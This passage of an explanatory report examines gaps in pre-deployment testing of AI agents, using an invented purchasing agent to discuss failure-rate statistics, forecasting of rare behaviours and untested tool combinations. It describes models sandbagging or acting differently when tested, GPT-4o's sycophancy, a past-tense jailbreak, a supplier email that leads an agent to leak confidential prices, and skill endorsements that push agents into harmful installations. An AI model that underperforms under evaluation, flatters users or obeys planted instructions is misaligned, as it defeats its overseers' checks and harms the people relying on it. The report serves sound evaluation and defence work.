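# Evidence gaps in the pre-deployment testing of AI agents

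## What a pre-deployment test of an agent is meant to show

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a mail program, a web browser or a payment service, and acting on the results. In a pre-deployment test, the developer or an outside evaluator normally gives the agent a set of tasks under chosen conditions, scores the runs, and infers from the scores how it will behave in use. The test is useful mainly for this inference, since the test tasks rarely matter in themselves. After release, the agent works with real customers and real money, and nobody watches every run.

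Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on pre-deployment evaluations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from over 100 experts. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

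### From answering to acting

Testing a model that only answers prompts is fairly simple. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes the basic test as a prompt, a response, and some logic that grades the response. If the response is wrong, nothing happens in the world until a person reads it and acts on it. An agent acts directly, for example by sending an email or making a payment, and then continues from the result, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

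Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 20 steps. If mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects one, it completes 0.99^20, or about 82%, of its tasks correctly. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure could well be higher. But a tester who looked only at single steps would see 99% and miss how errors accumulate over a task.

Compounding is only part of the difference. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and list five assumptions of simple component testing that agents strain:

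- Repeating a test repeats the result. An agent can take different routes from the same starting point.
- Evidence about the parts adds up to evidence about the whole. Agents often fail in the hand-offs between planning, memory and tools, where each part works.
- Someone can write down correct behaviour as a relation between inputs and outputs. "Escalate when appropriate" resists that.
- Operating conditions fit into a fixed test set-up. Agents depend on outside services, changing data and what people say back to them.
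- A program that is correct on release day stays correct. An agent's memory and updates can shift what it does.

Mirto and colleagues still regard the older methods as necessary. They just cover less of the ground than they used to.

The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls a harness, is the software around the model that feeds it instructions, splits up tasks, keeps memory and executes its tool calls. A configuration is one specific set of model version, scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards, and a test result always belongs to a configuration, not to the model alone. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found faults in the grading and the tasks. After the team fixed these and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The first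 score was therefore low mainly because of the test and the scaffold, not the model. Anthropic does not divide the gain between the repairs and the new scaffold, so the case can't show how much the scaffold matters by itself.

The trajectory is the full sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run, and the outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run passed. If it checks only the outcome, it will pass an agent that paid the right invoice but searched through confidential salary files on the way. Requiring a particular sequence of steps causes a different error, because the grader will then fail an agent that found a good route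 nobody had anticipated.

The last pair of terms is capability, which is what an agent can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. An evaluator measures capability by trying to get the agent's best possible performance, and propensity by counting how often the agent does something unprompted. The two also support different safety claims. "It cannot pay a stranger" is a claim about capability, and anyone who gives an agent an unrestricted payment tool can no longer make it. They can only claim that "it does not pay strangers", which is a claim about propensity and must be stated with a rate.

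### An invented example

An employee emails a hypothetical office purchasing agent to request forty monitors. The agent reads the email, looks up approved suppliers in the company's files, compares prices on the web, asks the budget holder for approval, places the order and pays the invoice. It has 20 tools for this work, including tools for email, files, the web and payments.

The developer runs the agent 3,000 times in a mock office with made-up staff and suppliers. The failure it fears most is an unauthorised payment, meaning one that no budget holder approved or whose payee or amount differs from what the budget holder approved. A program compares every payment in every run with the list of approvals and finds no unauthorised payments. Based on this result, the developer wants to release the agent to a customer who will give it 200,000 tasks a month. Working at an even pace around the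 clock, the agent will complete as many tasks as the whole test contained in about eleven hours.

### Six premises between the test and the release

Suppose an agent makes no unauthorised payments in 3,000 runs in a mock office. Concluding from this that the agent is safe enough to release requires at least six further premises.

1. The developer deploys the configuration it tested. If somebody adds a twenty-first tool or raises the spending limit the week before launch, the 3,000 runs describe a different agent.
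2. The test conditions represent use. The made-up requests and invoices have to resemble real ones, including the muddled, the urgent and the fraudulent.
3. The grader catches the failures that matter. A program that only compares payments with approvals will pass a run in which the agent mails the company's bank details to a stranger.
4. The agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises a mock office might take more care there than in a real one.
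5. The sample is large enough for the claimed failure rate. A fault can be rare enough to stay out of 3,000 runs and still turn up regularly in 200,000 tasks a month.
6. Nothing relevant changes after release. Suppliers change their websites, the developer updates the model, and the agent's own memory fills up.

An evidence gap is a premise of the safety claim that the tests do not support. A gap does not show that the agent is dangerous. The purchasing agent may be harmless even if all six premises are unsupported, but the developer wouldn't know that from the test.

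More of one kind of evidence doesn't make up for the lack of another. Raising the number of runs from 3,000 to 300,000 would give the developer a much larger sample, but it wouldn't fix a grader that overlooks leaked bank details. The argument also holds only if every premise does. A developer who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be only about 53% sure (0.9^6) that the whole argument holds. That is the chance that the reasoning is right, not the chance that the agent is safe, and in practice the doubts will overlap.

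Developers seldom set these premises out one by one, which is a pity, since most of them are things somebody could check. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with over 100 contributors, come close to asking for it. Because results may depend heavily on the configuration and the evaluation set-up, they want every evaluation report to record:

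- the system version
- the environment and how the agent interacted with it
- the task
- the method used to draw out the behaviour
- the criteria for success
- the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk.

The premises belong in the last item. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, is a more formal place to state them.

Researchers have also studied the premises unevenly. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 deal mainly with how agents behave during evaluation, and only 14 with whether a result stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts do not measure their quality. The shortage of work on validity over time is still a concern, because the companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus warns that an agent which keeps information across sessions and takes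 in outside material may stop behaving as it did when it was approved.

### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, the "evaluation gap", to mean that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They say that current methods do not reliably measure capabilities or propensities, and they name three limits.

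Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions are a common cause, since a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut and so score above its real ability. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. For the purchasing agent, inflated scores undermine trust in the grader, and sandbagging undermines the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in testing and in deployment.

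The second limit is that even a sound score may not predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models fine-tuned (trained further) to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both studies concern models that answer people, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. The warmth result should still worry agent developers, because a late change of tone can seem too harmless to retest, and standard benchmarks would barely have detected its effect.

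Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Researchers got past models' safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. A tester could have tried thousands of harmful requests in the present tense, seen the model refuse them, and concluded that the safety training worked. More present-tense requests would not have exposed the weakness, because finding it required someone to think of trying the past tense.

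The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. It gives the example of April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, meaning how readily it flattered and agreed with its users. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. Any risk that a test fails to measure is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards.

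### What tests do well

None of this makes testing pointless. A lower bound is still a bound, and some conclusions need far less than six premises.

The safest conclusion to draw from a test is that a capability is present. If a purchasing agent works around the approval step in one run out of 3,000, it can do so, even if the other 2,999 runs are clean. Absence is much harder to establish. As the *International AI Safety Report* points out, performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and prompts, so a failure may only mean that the tester chose poor ones. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task on all of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. Developers can still act sensibly when they cannot rule a capability out. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude that the models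 would help novices develop biological weapons.

Tests are also good at catching known faults. If the purchasing agent once paid a duplicate invoice during a trial, the developer can turn that invoice into a test task and run it after every change to the model or the scaffold. Anthropic calls these regression tests and expects an agent to pass nearly all of them, so a drop in the score signals that something has broken. It suggests starting with as few as 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. That advice is about improving a product and doesn't establish how many tasks a safety claim would need.

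A test can also compare two versions of an agent. If the developer runs both through the same tasks with the same grader, some of the test's faults affect both and largely drop out of the difference. A mock office that is too easy raises both versions' scores, so the gap between them may be more reliable than either score. Other faults affect the versions differently and distort the comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark that instructed agents to reach a certain score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Comparing failure rates also requires some failures. If the old and new purchasing agents both finish 3,000 runs without an unauthorised payment, the developer still can't tell which makes fewer.

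## How rare a failure a test can rule out

The developer of the purchasing agent has recorded 3,000 test runs without an unauthorised payment. Suppose for now that the mock office resembles the real one, the grader catches every failure, and every premise holds except the one about sample size. The number of runs still limits how low a failure rate the developer can claim.

### The bound for zero failures

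Let p be the probability that a single run ends in an unauthorised payment, and suppose that the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

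For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

With 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%. At 200,000 tasks a month, a rate of 0.1% means about 200 unauthorised payments a month, and the test can't exclude that. The limit is not a forecast, and the true rate may well be zero. But quite a few bad agents would pass the same test:

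| True rate per task | Chance that 3,000 runs are all clean | Unauthorised payments a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 200 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 0.2 |

An agent that would make 20 unauthorised payments a month has about a 75% chance of a perfect score on the test. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs, equal to fifteen months of the customer's work. An agent failing at that rate would still make an unauthorised payment about every five months.

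One unauthorised payment in 3,000 runs raises the 95% limit to about 0.16%, and the developer then needs about 4,700 runs in total to bring it back to 0.1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers certifying learned control policies, notes that the required number of runs grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the rate the tester wants to certify.

Public safety benchmarks are mostly too small to rule out rates like these. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and a 59% chance on another benchmark, AdvBench. To rule out a rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight benchmarks have that many. Deployment simulation, which replays the start of real past conversations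 with a new model, is also limited in how rare a failure it can detect.

### Small rates over long runs

The bound applies to the failure rate per run, and an agent's run can have many steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the task, the chance of at least one such error over 500 steps is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. To keep the failure rate for the whole task at 0.1%, the agent would need a per-step error rate of about two in a million.

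A test made of short tasks can therefore greatly understate how often an agent might fail on long ones. If the 3,000 clean runs took 20 steps each and the customer's tasks take 500, each real task is as long as 25 test runs. Assuming all steps are equally risky, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.5% per task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors may not be independent, since one error can make the next more or less likely. The paper also cites a study of 2,518 trajectories in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Recovery hardly matters for unauthorised payments, because the money has gone by the time the agent could notice.

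Researchers have used data from METR to argue about how an agent's risk of failure changes over a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained the data well. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In 2026 he concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

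According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), time-horizon curves cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. If half the tasks suit an agent and half don't, it fails most of the unsuitable ones early. The tasks still running later are mainly suitable ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish this effect from a real fall.

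The disagreement becomes large at the reliability a payment system needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours and a constant failure rate is 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 52 seconds. If its failure rate instead falls along a Weibull curve (a standard curve in survival analysis) with a shape of 0.7, which is within the range analysts have reported for recent models, the limit is about 3 seconds. Kwa and colleagues considered their task set too small to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so testers can't use it to determine which figure is right.

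### Runs that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but test runs rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the other 29 runs of each scenario add no information. The effective sample size is then 100, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, and the test can't rule out about 5,900 unauthorised payments a month.

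Repeating a test can add little information. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so its results varied on only 35. These were ordinary successes and failures, not rare dangerous ones.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. A textbook correction then divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation. With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 194, and the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1.5%. This is only a rough guide, because a developer who has seen no failures has no variation from which to estimate ρ.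 Adding new scenarios is therefore safer than repeating existing ones.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, and one percentage point is still ten times the limit the purchasing agent's developer wants to claim.

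Published zeros are often hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks with 30 attempts each, while in the report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can simply replace n in the formula. A 0% reported without a denominator is even less informative, since it may be rounded. The paper covers one selected document per developer, so it can't show how common this kind of reporting is.

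### Attackers who search for the failure

The analysis so far assumes that the customer's tasks are random draws from the same pool as the test tasks, but a fraudster doesn't send random emails. If one in 1,000 differently worded invoices gets past the agent, and the fraudster sends 1,000 independent variants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A fraudster who learns from the rejections will need fewer attempts and can reuse any wording that works.

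Even innocent rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model paraphrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat safeguards, and estimated how likely other models were to answer harmfully. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, but a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

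A failure rate over random inputs does not limit what a determined attacker can achieve. A useful claim about attacks has to state at least how many attempts the attacker gets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies this approach to capabilities, with certificates that bound the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts.

### Ultra-high dependability

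Engineers of safety-critical software faced the sample-size problem long before language models existed. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

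In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

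They then looked for ways round this, starting with reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

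Redundancy can make failures rarer, but less so than it would if the failures were independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority result. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give the plausible explanation that some inputs are hard for every team.

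The same objection applies if the purchasing agent's developer adds a second model to review payments. Suppose each model lets through one bad payment in 1,000. Multiplying the rates gives a joint rate of one in a million, but this assumes the models fail independently, and a forged invoice that fools the first may well fool the second. The developer would again need millions of runs to check the joint rate directly.

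Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can be tested on them quickly. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day, and can be tested on it in a tenth of a second, needs 1.32 years. They set such cases aside because their subject was real-time software. The purchasing agent is closer to the exception, and its developer wants no more than one failure in a million tasks, a far easier target than an airliner's. If a run takes five minutes and the developer runs 1,000 at once, 3 million runs take about ten days. Butler and Finelli's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to every agent. Writing 3 million scenarios that differ from one another as much as real tasks do is probably harder than running them.

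### What prior evidence can add

Developers judge an agent by its test results and by what they already know, such as how earlier versions behaved and how carefully the team works. In a Bayesian analysis, the developer expresses this prior knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then reweights each rate by how probable the test results would be at that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing beforehand and gives every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of a further t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of another failure-free period as long as the test is exactly one half. If we count tasks instead of hours, a purchasing agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one, and about a 1.5% chance of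 going a month without one. These estimates are surely too pessimistic for most agents, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call their starting assumption rather unrealistic.

To represent an observer with real prior knowledge, they used a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which works roughly like an earlier record of a failures in b hours. The expected failure rate starts at a/b and falls to a/(b + t₀) after t₀ failure-free hours. Suppose an older version of the purchasing agent made two unauthorised payments in a million real tasks, and the developer counts that record in full for the new version. The expected rate is 2 in a million before the test and 1.994 in a million after 3,000 failure-free runs. The developer can now claim a low failure rate, but nearly all the support for that claim comes from the belief that the new version behaves like the old one.

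Their own example gives the same result. An observer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the chance was already 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of justified strong belief in a program's reliability and found each limited. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Experience with similar products helps if the products are in fact similar, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, and both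 the description and the proof can contain mistakes. Combining the sources helps somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. A limited release to a few customers adds real tasks to the record but exposes those customers to the risk of failure.

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly accepted this limit. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. An alternative is to design the surrounding systems so that they don't depend on a claim of extreme reliability. If the payment service rejects any payment without a matching approval, the agent's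 own failure rate matters much less.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, but a test with no failures still contains other information. For example, the agent may have come close to paying the wrong person in some runs. If near misses become more severe in a regular way as the sample grows, a tester can extrapolate to failures that haven't happened yet.

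Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Collect a set of test inputs from the same pool as the inputs the model will receive after release.
2. For each input, estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful response from the model's own output probabilities, or sample many responses and count.
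3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of inputs that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Fit that line.
5. For a release with n inputs, extend the line to the fraction 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst input.

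Suppose the worst purchasing scenario in 100 has a 10^−4 chance of causing an unauthorised payment, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−3 chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in scenarios, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 scenarios and about 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst scenario in 100,000 is therefore about a 2% chance of an unauthorised payment. Yet if the developer had run 3,000 such scenarios once each, the test would almost certainly have recorded no unauthorised payments.

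Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

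They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in cases where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same pool and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues checked it only for releases up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Their experiments also used single responses, not agents working through long tasks. For an agent, step 2 could take a lot of computation, because estimating a small probability for one scenario may mean running the whole task thousands of times.

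Angell and colleagues have since reduced the work that step takes, at least for single responses. They first showed that testing one response per question can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it produced only its most likely response. After 10,000 samples per question, it had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

To avoid sampling on that scale, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer was 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original, it counted as one thousandth of an answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around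 one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which many outside evaluators lack. They did not test it on reasoning models or on conversations with several turns.

### Later tests of the forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the Jones method to real user prompts marked as toxic, with worse results. The forecast was of the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. It was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the release was only about eight times the size of the test.

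They traced the error to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually raises the forecast, which is the safer direction. A curve in what should be a straight line can raise or lower it. The dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that occurs after release but not in the test, because this always lowers the forecast.

Suppose one purchasing task in 5,000 involves a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. A test with 1,000 scenarios drawn from real traffic has an 82% chance of containing no such task. A month of 200,000 tasks will contain about 40. If the agent's behaviour on ordinary invoices reveals little about its behaviour on these, no forecasting method can make up for the missing cases.

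Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "release", and trained the model so that its behavior on the test gave a more accurate forecast of its behavior on the release. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2.

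Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast is risky, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In an early trial without protection against this, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks training updates that would raise a risk score. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks, so the method's value for a commercial agent is still unknown.

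Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli had already answered this kind of argument in 1993, pointing out that an experiment can test a model of failures only where failures are common enough to observe, so it can't show that the model is right beyond that range. The toxic-prompt results, in which the forecasts went wrong well within the observable range, suggest that their caution still applies. For the purchasing agent, a forecast of frequent unauthorised payments would be a good reason to delay the release. A forecast of very few would be much weaker evidence for going ahead, because the forecast could also be low if the tests left out a kind of scenario in which the agent fails.

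## Untested combinations of tools, permissions and scaffolds

The purchasing agent has 20 tools, and its developer has probably seen each of them work hundreds of times in the 3,000 test runs. Those runs provide much less evidence about how the tools work together. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If a customer can switch each tool on or off, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of tools. There are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five tool calls.

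Permissions further increase the number of combinations. If each of 20 tools can be off, read-only or fully enabled, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible settings. The risk also depends on the data, since two tool calls that are harmless on a product catalogue may be harmful on a payroll file.

Many of these combinations will never occur, because an agent making a purchase would not sensibly start with the payment and end with the search for a supplier. Pairs of tools are also easy to cover. A run that uses six different tools exercises 15 pairs, so 3,000 runs could include every pair many times. But even if each of the 3,000 runs followed a different five-call sequence, they would include fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible sequences. Coverage is the share of the relevant situations and configurations that the tests exercised. It can be 100% for pairs and almost zero for sequences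 in the same test, so a developer who reports a coverage figure has to specify what it measures.

### How acceptable tools become harmful together

*SafeToolBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,200 adversarial instructions to tool-using models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download their medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Downloading a report and messaging a group are each ordinary actions, but together they can expose the user's health records to the whole group.

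In that example the user at least asked for the result. An agent can also leak data that nobody with authority asked it to send, if it has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and has a channel to the outside. Suppose the purchasing agent is looking for monitors:

1. It opens an email from a supplier. The quote includes a line asking buyers to reply with the prices they currently pay, so that the supplier can beat them.
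2. The agent wants a good price, so it opens the contracts folder and finds the confidential prices of two competing suppliers.
3. It sends those prices to the supplier.

The developer allowed each of these calls for a good reason. The agent has paid nobody, so a program that compares payments with approvals passes the run. The leak would not have happened this way if any of the three ingredients had been missing. An ordinary email tool can supply all three, because the inbox contains confidential messages, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send replies. Testing for the three ingredients is therefore not quite the same as testing three separate tools.

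Classifying tools by what they let in and out leaves far fewer combinations to test. If five of the 20 tools read private data, another four bring in outside text and another three send information out, then 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 of the 1,140 triples can do all three. The developer can test 60 triples quite thoroughly, and should also test the email tool by itself.

How often an agent follows planted instructions depends on the model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a 2024 benchmark in which an agent built on GPT-4 was vulnerable in about 24% of 1,054 cases, and in about 47% when the planted instructions were more forceful. Those rates are too old to apply to current agents, but they show why developers shouldn't assume that an agent will ignore instructions planted in an email.

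### Experiments on combined skills

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents produce harmful outcomes by combining skills that are harmless on their own. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and functions that people add to an agent. The researchers ran three experiments in mock environments and counted a trial as harmful only if the agent reached a specified bad outcome, not if it just described one. Most trials ran five times.

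The first experiment had 150 cases, each with one skill that only looked things up and another that could change something, such as access rights or network settings. A harmful chain required the agent to find a target with the first skill and act on that target with the second. No agent completed a harmful chain with only the look-up skill. The average rate across nine models was 1.4% with only the acting skill and 33.6% with both skills and a neutrally worded task.

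The rates for single skills are near zero partly because the scoring rule requires both halves of a harmful chain. A more informative result is that the agents connected the skills without much prompting, since explicitly telling them to use both raised the average only to 35.9%. Results varied widely by model, with DeepSeek-V4 completing the harmful chain in 91.5% of neutral trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

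In the second experiment, a skill that was presented as a security reviewer endorsed installing a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. Each of five models made 401 installation decisions with the endorsement and 401 without it. The average rate of harmful installation rose from 1.1% to 83.9%. Four of the models installed the harmful skill at least 96% of the time after the endorsement, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 25% of the time.

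In the remaining experiment, which is the closest to the purchasing agent's work, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases from areas such as finance, personnel and supply chains. They approved 15.7% of the requests when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was an ordinary, related task description, and 34.0% when another skill added an assessment that sounded like authorisation but was not. More than half of the rise came from relevant context alone, without a second skill. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by treating "this supplier meets our policy" as the budget holder's approval.

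Xie and colleagues built their cases to contain a harmful combination, so the 33.6% rate does not mean that a third of all tool pairs are dangerous. Their mock environments also left out the access rules and background noise of a working system. Still, the experiments show that reviewing two skills separately can miss failures that are very common once an agent has both.

In one model, the risk of a path (a sequence of skills) is r = a × q, where a is the chance that the agent takes the path and q is the chance of harm if it does. A developer can lower either one. Better training might make the agent less likely to send confidential prices to a supplier, while blocking outgoing attachments makes an attempt less likely to cause harm.

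To extend this to many paths, Xie and colleagues use the approximation 1 − (1 − r)^N, where N is the number of paths and r is their average risk. With 1,140 paths and an average risk of one in 100,000, this gives about 1.1%. The formula treats failures as independent, though Xie and colleagues do not claim that real failures are. It can also overstate the risk, because an agent takes only a few paths in each task and must take some old paths less often when it gains new ones. The number of paths is therefore a better guide to how much there is to test than to how dangerous the agent is.

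Existing benchmarks omit some of these combinations. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) presents SafeAudit, a method that derives safety rules from a benchmark's cases and then searches for unsafe tool interactions that those rules don't stop. With 500 generated cases, SafeAudit found more of these gaps across three benchmarks than two other methods with the same budget. The agents ran on small, older models, and in some environments all three methods found relatively few gaps. The procedure is the useful part for developers because it lets them measure what their own test suites miss.

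### Covering arrays

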